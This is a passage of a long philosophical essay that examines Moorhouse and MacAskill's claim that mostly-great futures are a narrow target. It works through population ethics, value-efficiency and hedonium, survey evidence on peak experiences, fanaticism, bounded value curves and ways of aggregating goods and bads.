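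Olson and Ord (2021) reach a gloomier result in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*. In their model, some fraction of civilisations like ours expand in all directions and fill every galaxy they reach. They combine this model with the Self-Indication Assumption, a disputed rule that we should reason as if we were a random draw from all possible observers. The rule favours universes with many civilisations in our position, and therefore universes that expanding civilisations have been slow to fill.

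They apply it by dividing the prior probability of each speed by the cube of that speed. Someone who began with equal odds on expansion at 10% and at 90% of the speed of light should then favour the slower speed by 729 to 1. In their model, the volume a civilisation can reach also grows with the cube of its speed, so at 10% of light speed it would reach a thousandth of the volume light can, or about 20 million galaxies. The same reasoning lowers the chance that a civilisation like ours expands at all. If a search of the sky found no other civilisations, that would partly reverse the shift towards slower speeds.

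Even then, on a linear view, an ideal Milky Way would have only one 20-millionth of the value of an ideal future that used everything within reach. Rival civilizations and slow ships can shrink what is within reach by several orders of magnitude, but size would still matter unless they kept us close to home.

### Whether more happy people make the world better

A more basic objection is that the extra lives don't count. Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. Plant (2023), in a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, complains that MacAskill dismisses this view too quickly, even though philosophers such as Johann Frick and Melinda Roberts defend something like it. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, but most people of the far future will exist only if we act in certain ways. It is unclear how we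 could benefit or harm someone who might never exist. If a policy leads to Bob being born instead of Angela, it hasn't made anyone's life better than it would have been.

On this view, filling 20 billion galaxies with happy people may add no value, and a society that stays in the Milky Way loses nothing by being small. Some people hold an asymmetric version, on which creating happy lives is neutral but creating miserable ones is bad, so they see a larger future mainly as a greater risk of creating miserable lives.

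Neutrality has difficulties too. If adding a person with a good life leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person with a better life, then the two enlarged worlds must be equally good. Yet the second is better for her and worse for nobody. Defenders can say that the enlarged worlds are neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the original. But that gives up completeness, the assumption that any two worlds can be ranked against each other, which the scale for measuring futures requires.

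The future's size might also matter to someone who cares only about people alive today. Bostrom argues that we can't rule out a breakthrough in life extension that lets some of them live to use the resources of space. If 10 billion people shared 20 billion galaxies, each would get two. It's hard to say whether anyone could benefit from a second galaxy. Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem vastly happier than people of modest means, but future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers.

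The total view, on which every happy life adds to the value of the world, also has a well-known problem. It implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than billions of excellent ones. Plant says that many philosophers still consider this a reason to reject the view outright. The figure of one in 20 billion depends on which of these theories is right, and philosophers are far from agreeing.

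### Infinite value and distant trading partners

Even someone who accepts a linear view might not want as many galaxies as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three other goals a classical utilitarian might pursue. She could try to produce infinite value. She could attempt *acausal trade*, in which civilisations that can never communicate cooperate by predicting what each other would do. Or, if we live in a simulation, she could try to bargain with whoever runs it.

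All three might bring diminishing returns, because a sensible civilisation would start with the most promising projects or partners. Suppose each attempt to create infinite value uses the resources of one galaxy, and the attempts have independent chances of success of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Trying all of them gives about a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. The first attempt alone provides more than half of that chance, so a society confined to the Milky Way could be mostly great.

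Such projects may all be impossible. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, a study of the physical limits on life, finds it implausible that conscious material life could last forever in any universe, though it leaves open some exotic possibilities, such as life arising in new "baby universes". A utilitarian might still prefer a small chance of infinite value to any finite number of galaxies full of happy lives.

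Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the best future in this example needs fewer resources but is no easier to reach. One galaxy is enough only if its inhabitants devote it to a strange project that most people would never consider, and a universe full of contented people who never attempt the project scores close to zero. They also doubt that additional resources must bring diminishing returns. Some ways of comparing infinite quantities rank two infinite sources of value above one, so a utilitarian who had learned to make the first would want the resources to make more.

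## How much better the best uses of resources could be

On a linear view, people could settle all 20 billion galaxies and still miss nearly all the value within reach. Suppose they build happy, free societies everywhere, but another use of the same matter and energy would have produced a thousand times as much value. Their future is worth about 0.001 of what it could have been.

The *value-efficiency* of a use is the value it produces per unit of resources. If the best feasible future is close to perfect, the value of any other future is the share of resources it uses multiplied by the average value-efficiency of those uses, relative to the best use. A civilisation that uses 80% of the galaxies at 60% of the best efficiency achieves 48% of the best feasible value, so its future falls just short of mostly great.

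### One best arrangement

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most large futures would fail on efficiency. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. On a linear view, each large enough parcel of resources adds its value to the total separately.
2. Some arrangement of resources therefore produces more value per unit than any other, since an exact tie is unlikely.
3. The best possible outcome repeats this arrangement as often as resources allow.
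4. Few of the other things people are likely to do with resources are even half as efficient.
5. So a mostly-great future must consist largely of this arrangement, or of things very like it.

If value is linear in resources, the best use of them is to copy whichever arrangement produces the most value per unit, just as someone who wants as much rice as possible for her money should spend all of it on the cheapest brand. The arrangement could be a whole planet with a long history, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A universe of copies strikes many people as a poor ideal, but that is a reason to doubt linear views rather than the first three steps of the argument.

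The cheapest brand may be only slightly cheaper than the next, however, so the fourth step needs its own defence. Suppose a civilisation uses everything within reach, puts a share *x* of it into the best arrangement, and gets a fraction *r* of the best efficiency from the rest. Its future is mostly great if

*x* + (1 − *x*)*r* ≥ ½, or *x* ≥ (½ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

For a future to be half as valuable as the best achievable one, half of all resources must go to the best arrangement if everything else is worthless. If everything else is 40% as efficient as the best arrangement, 17% is enough, and if it is 50% as efficient, none is needed.

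Moorhouse and MacAskill remark that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value. This is true but gives the fourth step little support, because most ways of arranging matter are rubble or gas, which nobody would choose. The step has to hold for the uses people are likely to choose.

### Hedonium

For hedonists, the best arrangement of resources is *hedonium*. Shulman (2012), in the blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, defines it as "computronium" (fully developed computing hardware) optimised to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and calls its counterpart for pain "dolorium". The Sun gives off vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and efficient computers could run minds on much less energy than brains need. So if a civilisation turned a sizeable share of a galaxy into hedonium, all the human and animal life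 on the galaxy's planets would hardly affect the total amount of pleasure.

People with other values would want something else. According to the EA Forum's entry *Hedonium*, some writers use "utilitronium" more broadly, for whatever a theory treats as the ultimate bearer of value, such as satisfied preferences. A hedonist and someone who would reject a future of happiness machines could agree that few futures come close to the best, yet disagree completely about which ones do.

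Shulman asked whether pain takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure. He expects the two to be equally efficient, because a designer could set either one to its maximum. A reader objected that horrific pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that evolution wired animals this way and that artificial minds needn't copy the wiring. Simon Knutsson pointed out that the comparison leaves out the resources needed to make the hardware, which might be fewer for pain.

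Another reader doubted that anyone would produce much of either. If civilisations compete as they spread, those that spend their resources on survival and reproduction instead of bliss will win. That supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's view that the best use is unlikely to come about by default.

### How the result depends on the spread

A lognormal distribution can illustrate how rare good uses of resources might be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of value-efficiency. The 99.99th percentile of a normal distribution is 3.719 standard deviations above the median, so a use at that percentile is e^(3.719σ) times as efficient as the median use. A use at least half as efficient as that one must lie at least 3.719 − 0.693/σ standard deviations above the median, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

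| Spread (σ) | Benchmark use compared with the median use | Uses that reach half the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 times | 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times | 17% |
| 0.5 | 6.4 times | 1% |
| 1 | 41 times | 0.12% |
| 2 | 1,700 times | 0.04% |

The same kind of curve can therefore support either side. The share drops below 1%, the rough limit for a fussy view, when the benchmark use is more than about six times as efficient as the median use.

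Moorhouse and MacAskill state their claim in terms of *fat-tailed* distributions, in which extreme cases are common enough to account for much of the total. But good uses can be rare even without a fat tail, because their rarity depends on how far typical uses fall below the benchmark. Under an exponential distribution, which is not fat-tailed, exactly 1% of uses reach half the 99.99th percentile.

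The table, which describes uses of resources, also describes whole futures only if each future puts all its resources into one use. If millions of groups each choose their own use, the results average out, as they did across the 10,000 regions of space in the model of random factors. With σ = 1, every such future gets about 4% of the benchmark efficiency. That is a poor result only if at least one future in 10,000 is devoted mainly to a use near the benchmark.

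### Health programmes

Wealth, city sizes, the popularity of creative works and scientific citations all have fat tails. The good that charitable programmes do per dollar is a closer comparison. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Ord (2013) compares 108 health programmes in developing countries by the years of healthy life they save per $1,000. The results range from 0.02 to 300, with a median of 5, so the best programme does 15,000 times as much good per dollar as the worst and 60 times as much as the median.

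Errors in the estimates can exaggerate such gaps. A 2012 note on the podcast page *Giving what we can* records that the compendium Ord drew on originally gave an incorrect figure for treating intestinal worms. Ord replies that even if the best programmes were ten times worse than they seem and the worst ten times better, they would still differ by a factor of 150.

*How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), a collection of data by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds a similar pattern in other fields. In the larger datasets, the top 2.5% of programmes are roughly 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the average. The article argues that the true gap is smaller and estimates that the best measurable programmes are usually 3 to 10 times as good as the average.

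If "best" means the top 2.5% and the distribution is lognormal, those estimates imply a σ between about 0.5 and 1.3. Between 0.9% and 0.07% of programmes would then reach half the benchmark, which fits a fussy view, though 0.9% only just does. Results also vary widely by field. The top 2.5% of education programmes in poorer countries were 20 times as good as the average, but the top 2.5% in a British collection were only about twice as good, which implies that roughly 3% reach half the benchmark. A lognormal curve also leaves out harmful uses, but about 19% of the American social programmes in the article made people worse off.

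A bigger limitation of this evidence is that all the health programmes produce the same good. They differ in how cheaply they produce it, and an advanced civilisation could remove most of that spread by adopting the cheapest method. Differences between the things people might choose to produce would remain, and the health figures don't measure those.

### Peak experiences

Moorhouse and MacAskill look to the quality of experience for evidence about the goods themselves. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If "a few" means five, that makes each second worth about 60 million ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both men were probably exaggerating and doubt that either would have died a decade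 earlier to have the experience again.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) tried to get more systematic evidence in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, which proposes that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they surveyed people online and kept 97 responses after removing 13 that looked like bots or jokes. Each person recalled their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, rated them from 0 to 10, and said how many times more intense the top experience was than the second.

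The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Among the 77 people whose answers about pleasure were clear and consistent, the middle half ranged from 1.5 to 3.5. If a single step down from the top halves the intensity, seven such steps would reduce it by a factor of more than 100.

Most people also described a larger gap than their own ratings implied. Someone might rate two experiences 10 and 8, a ratio of 1.25, but say that the first was twice as intense. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use the scale evenly up to about 8 and then squeeze everything more intense into the last two points.

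They also simulated people whose experiences followed either a bell curve or a lognormal curve with σ = 1, and the lognormal curve matched the answers better. But they first rescaled every set of results to run from 0 to 1, so the match is evidence about the shape of the distribution but not much about the size of σ. Taken literally, the answers imply a very large spread. By a rough calculation, for the top experience to be typically twice as intense as the second, σ must be about 1.7 if people are choosing from 10 memories and about 3.3 if they are choosing from 1,000.

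There are good reasons not to take these answers literally. Thirteen of the 77 people rated their second most pleasurable experience higher than their most pleasurable one, and people may say "twice as intense" when they just mean "clearly more intense". The sample was small, and memories of extreme events can be unreliable. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy treat the answers as numerical intuitions with considerable measurement error.

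### Whether pleasure comes in ratios

Even honest answers about intensity mean little unless intensity has a zero and equal units. Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension of experience. That would let us rank pleasures and pains on one scale with a natural zero, but it wouldn't guarantee that the scale's units are equal.

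Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine finding the units by raising someone's pleasure very gradually from neutral and counting each increase she notices. This works only if every noticeable step is the same size. If she reports 48 steps and each adds a fixed amount, her final pleasure is 48 times as intense as the first step. If each step instead adds 10% to the previous intensity, the same 48 reported steps multiply the intensity by about 100.

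Trade-offs may be a better guide, since value-efficiency depends on how good an experience is, and intensity is only one part of that. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest asking how many pleasant days a person would replace with bland ones to get one more day as good as the best of her life. This trade would resemble the gambles that define the value of a future.

### Whether pleasure has a ceiling

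Human pleasure must have some biological limit. A neuron needs a short pause before it can fire again, and strong feelings probably take energy, so evolution would tend to favor feelings no stronger than necessary. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that we can't infer where the limit is from the fact that it exists.

Shulman adds that such limits needn't apply to designed minds. He suggests that orgasm may be less intense than the pain of a deadly injury because an animal's death prevents far more offspring than a single mating produces. Someone designing a mind would have no reason to copy that imbalance.

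There might also be a limit on how good any possible mind could feel. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes a view on which no pleasure exceeds perfect contentment. Some Epicureans similarly hold that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If such views are right, no mind could feel much better than a contented human being.

Even if pleasure has a ceiling, value-efficiency could still vary widely, because some contented minds, like the happiness machines, might need far fewer resources to run than a human one. Someone who thinks contentment is worth more in a richer mind would deny that the minds needing fewer resources are just as good. And someone who thinks contentment is good only because it removes a lack may see no gain in creating contented minds.

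### Lives nobody has lived

The best experiences people have had may be a poor guide to the best that are possible. *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom 2008) is written as a letter from an imaginary future being to the people of today. The being says that the reader's best moment is no closer to its own life than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun. To reach such a life, people would have to make their lives secure, expand their minds and raise their capacity for wellbeing. The letter's underlying argument is that there may be goods no human being can perceive, just as people with no ear for music wouldn't know what they lacked.

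Carlsmith makes a similar case. He thinks familiar utopias are too much like present life with the problems removed. People who imagine them make the same mistake as the apes in an example of Bostrom's, who list plenty of bananas among the advantages of becoming human. Carlsmith argues that people's best moments show life can be at least that good, and he would be surprised if human brains were near the limit. A brain runs on only about 20 watts, its signals travel at hundreds of metres per second at most, and small changes in its chemistry already make a dramatic difference to what life is like.

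Carlsmith also says how he is most likely to be wrong. Vastly different minds may be possible, but humans might be unable to value anything much deeper or more intense than what they have now. In that case, σ would be small because of what people care about.

In *Reinventing Cockaigne*, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2012) criticizes writing like Bostrom's, comparing it to medieval tales of Cockaigne, a land where food rains from the sky. He argues that the rhetoric hides how little anyone knows about what such a life would be like and makes the present look worse than it is. Bostrom writes elsewhere of music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak, and Hauskeller observes that readers then start to think of Mozart as inferior, although nobody has heard the better music.

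Hauskeller is criticising arguments for transforming human beings, but his point applies equally to any confident estimate of σ. We can't say how good an experience is if we can't describe it. But the best possible lives could still be far better than ours. Bostrom's apes couldn't have judged music or mathematics, and they would have been wrong to conclude that human life offered little that theirs lacked.

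### What follows from not knowing

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if we are merely unsure whether value-efficiency has a fat tail, the distribution we should expect has one, so our ignorance supports their conclusion. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman, who shows in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about the structure of a problem makes extreme outcomes more probable in our forecasts, even after we have learned from the data. This happens because a limited amount of data reveals little about extremes, as he explains in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007).

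Suppose σ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1, and the median use is equally good in both cases. If we blend the two distributions, the 99.99th percentile is about 34 times the median, and only 0.11% of uses reach half that 99.99th-percentile value. The target then looks about as narrow as if we were sure that σ was 1.

But if σ is 0.1, no likely use is anywhere near 34 times as good as the median. The benchmark is only 1.5 times the median, and nearly every use is at least half as good as the benchmark. So the chance that a randomly chosen use reaches half of the true benchmark is about 50%. This second calculation better fits the definition of a best feasible future, because that definition relies on an observer who knows far more than anyone does today and would presumably know σ.

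Uncertainty about the tail therefore affects what is worth doing, even though it doesn't make it nearly certain that the target is narrow. Moving from the median use to the benchmark gains 40 times the median's value if σ is 1, but less than half of the median's value if σ is 0.1. If the two cases are equally likely, about 99% of the expected gain from finding better uses comes from the case where σ is 1, so someone deciding whether to look for them should give that case most of the weight.

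## Whether value levels off: bounded moral views

The size of the universe and the quality of the best possible lives make the common-sense utopia look tiny only if value keeps growing in proportion to resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such linear views have an implication that seems fanatical, which is that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If the utopia makes ideal use of one star out of the 10²² within reach, its value on a linear view is 10⁻²². The gamble is worth at least 0.00001 × 0.9, or about 10¹⁷ times as much.

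The size of this gap matters because if the utopia were worth 0.0001, the illustrative figure in the paper's table, it would be about ten times as good as the gamble.

Someone with a linear view can still refuse the gamble, but many people will deny that it is even the better prospect. The obvious defense of their position is that value levels off.

### Why every way out has a cost

Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if, on that theory, any guaranteed good, however great, is worse than an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard fanaticism is to avoid. They imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. Then he offers 100 years at about 99.8%, and he keeps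 making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks excellent. But after 50,000 swaps, she holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

They prove that every theory must have at least one of these features:

- *Recklessness*, their word for fanaticism. The last ticket really is better than the first.
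- *Timidity*. At some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity*. Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

If a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, timidity amounts to an upper limit on value. Near that limit, having ten times as many happy years adds almost no value, so it makes sense to refuse the swap.

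But a limit on value also has strange results. Suppose that ten billion happy years come extremely close to the limit, and that there are two bets on a coin flip. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On this view, the first bet is better, because the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra happy years.

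Someone might instead ignore very small probabilities. If she ignores anything up to 0.001%, she can reject the gamble on the near-best future. But this gives her no reason to reject a gamble with a 0.0011% chance, which hardly seems more sensible.

Fanaticism leads to paradoxes too. In the St Petersburg game, the prize is 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the game is better than any prize it can give. Whatever a player wins, she should want to give it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory has this kind of problem, and that under weak assumptions fanatics must also prefer any chance of infinite value to any finite value for certain.

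Some philosophers would rather accept fanaticism than the consequences of avoiding it. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that avoiding it means, among other things, letting our rankings depend on events in ancient Egypt that nobody can affect. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends a version of this argument against objections from Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell. Beckstead and Thomas also point out that intuition may be a poor guide here, since nobody can really picture payoffs this large. The 0.001% gamble therefore counts against linear views but doesn't refute them, and much depends on how plausible the bounded alternatives are.

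### A limit on the value of the whole universe

To see what a limit does, let *x* be the amount of good in a future, counted in common-sense utopias of one star each, and let its value be

*f*(*x*) = 1 − 2⁻ˣ

The first utopia is worth 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and the third adds 0.125, with the total approaching a limit of 1. Ten utopias are worth about 0.999. The 0.001% gamble is now worth at most 0.00001, so one utopia is far better than the gamble, as common sense suggests.

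Efficiency also matters much less, because a civilisation can make up for using resources poorly by using more of them. If people settled all 10²² stars but used each one only a billionth as efficiently as the utopia does, they would still produce as much good as 10 trillion utopias, so the value would be practically 1.

All this assumes that *x* counts only what humanity produces. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural bounded view would limit the value of the universe as a whole. On leading theories, the universe is far larger than the part we can observe, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity would then add only a little to an enormous total, and over such a small range a smooth value curve is almost a straight line.

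Suppose the rest of the universe contains an amount *K* of good, enough to bring it halfway to the limit. The value of the universe is 1 − 2^(−*x*/*K*), and the slope of the curve at *x* = *K* is about 0.347/*K*. If humanity adds an amount *h*, the tangent at that point predicts a gain of

0.347 × *h*/*K*

If the most humanity could add is a millionth of *K*, the true gain falls short of this prediction by at most one part in about three million. Doubling the resources therefore almost exactly doubles the value. The common-sense utopia is again worth about 10⁻²² as much as the best future, and the view is as fussy as a linear one.

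Something similar happens on average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average wellbeing of everyone in them. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) start with 10 billion people at wellbeing 1. Raising all of them to 2 gives a higher average than adding any number of new people at 1.5. Now suppose there are also 10²⁰ beings elsewhere at wellbeing 1, whom nobody can affect. Raising the 10 billion people to 2 then lifts the average by about 10⁻¹⁰, and adding just over 20 billion people at 1.5 lifts it by more, so the number of people added matters again when the background population is large enough. Tarsney and Thomas prove this kind of result for many views that don't simply add up value. They argue that the real background population, which includes animals that lived in the past and perhaps distant aliens, is at least orders of magnitude larger than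 the present human population.

Still, a small share of the total doesn't guarantee a nearly straight curve. What humanity adds must be small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, and that distance depends on the curve. Here are two bounded curves that both put a single utopia halfway to the limit when nothing else exists. The table gives what the utopia adds as a share of what 10²² utopias would add:

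| Good elsewhere, in utopias | Curve 1 − 2⁻ˣ | Curve *x*/(1 + *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10²² | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 10²⁵ | 0.5 | 10⁻²² |

On the first curve, good things elsewhere shrink every possible gain by the same factor, so they don't change how humanity's possible futures compare. Someone who accepts that curve can hold that the value of the whole universe is bounded and still have an easygoing view.

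But everything humanity does then becomes almost worthless if the universe is full. With 100 utopias elsewhere, even the best future adds less than 10⁻³⁰. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that we are alone, practically all the expected value of any decision comes from that possibility. The second curve has the same effect when there are 10²⁵ utopias elsewhere. So for people who don't know how full the universe is, a view that sets a low limit on its total value may not be linear in practice. But the well-informed observer in Moorhouse and MacAskill's measure might know that it is full.

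Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of reasoning very strange. In one of their cases, the historians of a utopia can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory on which the past was horrible. If the past was good, value is already close to the limit, and benefiting everyone alive adds almost nothing. So a policy that benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, may be better than one that benefits everyone alive if it is false. They also think nobody could plausibly claim that transforming the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people has trivial value just because wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies.

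### A limit on what humanity adds

A *difference-making view* avoids this dependence by counting only what humanity adds. The limit must also be low enough for humanity to approach with the resources it can reach. Otherwise, the curve is again almost straight.

The main objection is that these views violate *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. It is hard to see how an option like that could fail to be better. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, give an example with a fair coin, where *s* is a small bonus:

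| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + *s* | 0 | 20 + *s* |

Option A leads to a world worth 10 or 20, with equal chances. Option B leads to a world worth 10 or 20 + *s*, also with equal chances, so B dominates A. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, whereas B may make none. Suppose we score each option by the average square root of the difference it makes. A then scores 3.16, and B beats it only if *s* is more than 20. (Greaves and colleagues put the threshold at 2.5, but the square root gives 20.)

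An upper limit on value makes the violation worse. With the curve 1 − 2⁻ˣ, A scores 0.999 and B scores at most 0.5, so no bonus, even one that would fill the universe with happy lives, can make B better than A.

Difference-making can also defeat itself when several groups practise it. In another of their examples, two people each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and whenever one person's risky project fails, the other's succeeds. If both choose the risky project, together they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. But each dislikes the risk of making no difference, so both choose the safe project, and the outcome is worse because of the harm. Two civilisations that each cared about their own contribution could make the same mistake.

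A defender can reply that Greaves and colleagues claim only that such preferences can't be purely benevolent. They leave open whether something else, such as the wish for a meaningful life, could justify them. But this reply helps a person explain her choices more than it supports a theory of which futures are better.

*Better difference-making views*, a post on the same problem, proposes a more promising repair, which is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. Doing nothing gives worlds worth 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + *s*. A then makes differences of 10 and 10, while B makes differences of 10 and 10 + *s*, so B comes out better. This removes the violation in this example, but the sorted differences are no longer the differences anyone actually makes if the coin lands heads.

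### Adding up goods and bads

Even if we accept a low limit on the value humanity adds, we still have to decide how to count suffering and other bad things. Suppose one unit of bads exactly cancels one unit of goods on a linear view, and *b* units of bads on their own have a value of −(1 − 2⁻ᵇ), which mirrors the curve for goods.

*Separate aggregation* applies the curve to goods and bads on their own and then adds the results. *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the curve once. The two methods can give very different answers:

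| Future | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 goods, no bads | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| 10²² stars, one of them bad | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With separate aggregation, the tenth unit of goods adds very little because the value of goods is already near its limit, but the first unit of bads subtracts 0.5. Five goods and no bads are therefore better than ten goods and one bad. With joint aggregation, ten goods and one bad count the same as nine goods.

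In the last row, a civilisation fills every star within reach and gets all but one right, yet still falls just short of a mostly-great future. This is Moorhouse and MacAskill's main reason for calling separate aggregation fussy. One star is the same fraction of the reachable stars as about four millionths of a cent is of the world's wealth, which they put at $400 trillion.

When goods are close to their limit, separate aggregation gives a future a value of about 2⁻ᵇ, where b is the number of stars' worth of bads it contains. Ten bad stars out of 10²² therefore reduce its value to about 0.001. Lowering the benchmark doesn't help much, because if even the best feasible future contained five stars' worth of bads, a mostly-great future could contain no more than six.

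But under separate aggregation the absolute amount of bads matters, so small civilisations are much safer. Suppose a civilisation produces one unit of bads for every thousand units of goods. Its future is worth 0.99 if it produces the goods of ten star systems, 0.5 at a thousand systems, and 0.001 at ten thousand. Separate aggregation is therefore quite easygoing about futures that stay small and nearly free of suffering, including the common-sense utopia. It is fussy overall only if most futures are large, or if most small ones contain a lot of suffering. It also implies that a civilisation with a few flaws should stop growing, which many people will find hard to believe.

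A higher limit would make the view more tolerant of bads. If the curves level off at a scale of 10¹⁶ stars instead of one, a future can be mostly great even if nearly a millionth of its resources go to bads. But the common-sense utopia is then worth only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the view no longer fits the intuition that motivated a limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that such a view comes closer to a linear one. But at this scale it is still far from linear, because a future with no bads can be mostly great if one star in a million is used ideally.

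Another problem, raised by a reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, is that it's unclear whether separate aggregation should count moments, whole lives or galaxies. Suppose everyone in a vast civilisation has a wonderful life that includes a few headaches. If we count lives, there are no bads and the value is about 1. If we count moments, the headaches add up to far more than a star's worth of bads, and the value is about 0. Anyone who uses separate aggregation needs a principled reason to choose one unit over the others.

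Many people also think suffering should weigh more than the mirrored curve allows. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there should be no meaningful limit on how bad things can get. Suppose there were such a limit, and the world already contained 20 stars' worth of bads and nothing good. Adding a trillion more stars' worth of misery would then lower the world's value by less than 0.000001. Under separate aggregation, a hundred-thousandth of a utopia would more than make up for that loss.

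If we remove the lower limit, each unit of bads might reduce the future's value by 0.69, the initial slope of the curve for goods. Two bad stars out of 10²² would then make the whole future worse than extinction.

### Scale tipping

Joint aggregation doesn't give this outsized weight to tiny amounts of bads, but it has an odd feature that Moorhouse and MacAskill call *scale tipping*. If a million galaxies of goods exactly cancel a million galaxies of bads, the total is zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises the total to one unit of goods, and the value jumps to 0.5, so the future is mostly great. Adding one bad star instead lowers the value to −0.5.

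The jump is a smaller problem than it first looks, because it affects only futures whose goods and bads balance to within a few stars, and almost no large future will be that evenly balanced.

Joint aggregation seems harder to accept away from the balance point. If 60% of the stars are paradises and 40% are places of misery, the goods exceed the bads by 2 × 10²¹ units, and the value is almost exactly 1. Joint aggregation makes eutopia easy partly because even an astronomical amount of suffering barely affects the value once enough happiness outweighs it.

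The same reader suggested that a variable-value view handles both cases better. Such a view multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. When goods and bads balance, the average is zero, and one extra utopia barely changes it. If paradises count as 1 and places of misery as −1, the future with 60% paradises has an average of 0.2 and is worth 0.2. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng first proposed a view of this kind, and agreed that it avoids scale tipping. But the view still has to be a difference-making one, because otherwise it becomes linear in practice.

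The averaging view is also less easygoing than it seems. On a view that limits total value, people can make up for mediocre lives by creating more of them, but adding more mediocre lives does not raise their average. If the best possible lives are a thousand times as good as those in the common-sense utopia, that utopia is worth at most a thousandth of the best future.

### When extinction comes out ahead

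The lack of a lower limit is also a problem for joint aggregation. If the worst feasible future is worth −10,000, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, a one-in-10,000 chance of it would outweigh a near-certainty of the best future. If badness has no limit and the worst future fills 10²² stars with misery, a chance of about one in 10²² is enough. Hardly anyone can be that confident that the future won't go terribly wrong, so on such a view early extinction would probably be better than survival. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that survival might still be better if aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe and be more likely than us to fill it with misery.

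A defender can soften the conclusion by setting a limit on how bad a future can be. If the worst future is worth −10, extinction is better only when the chance of that future is above 9%. But once the world is close to that limit, further suffering counts for almost nothing. It could then be better to accept a 50% chance of vastly more misery for a 50% chance of enough happiness to outweigh the existing misery. The defender has to choose between a view that often favours extinction and one that is callous about worlds that are already terrible. Linear views avoid this particular dilemma because goods and bads both keep counting in full.

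### How narrow the slice is

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few of the possible views are easygoing, because most fail at least one of four conditions. In their scheme, an easygoing view must set a limit on value, apply that limit only to what humanity adds, set it low, and aggregate jointly.

But counting the combinations is little help in judging how likely each is to be true. Suppose someone is 60% confident that value has a limit. Assuming each previous claim holds, she is 50% confident that the limit applies only to what humanity adds, 80% confident that it is low, and 60% confident in joint aggregation. Her confidence in an easygoing view is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 14%. Someone who considers the same views but finds the 0.001% gamble absurd might put these figures at 90%, 80%, 95% and 80%, which gives about 55%.

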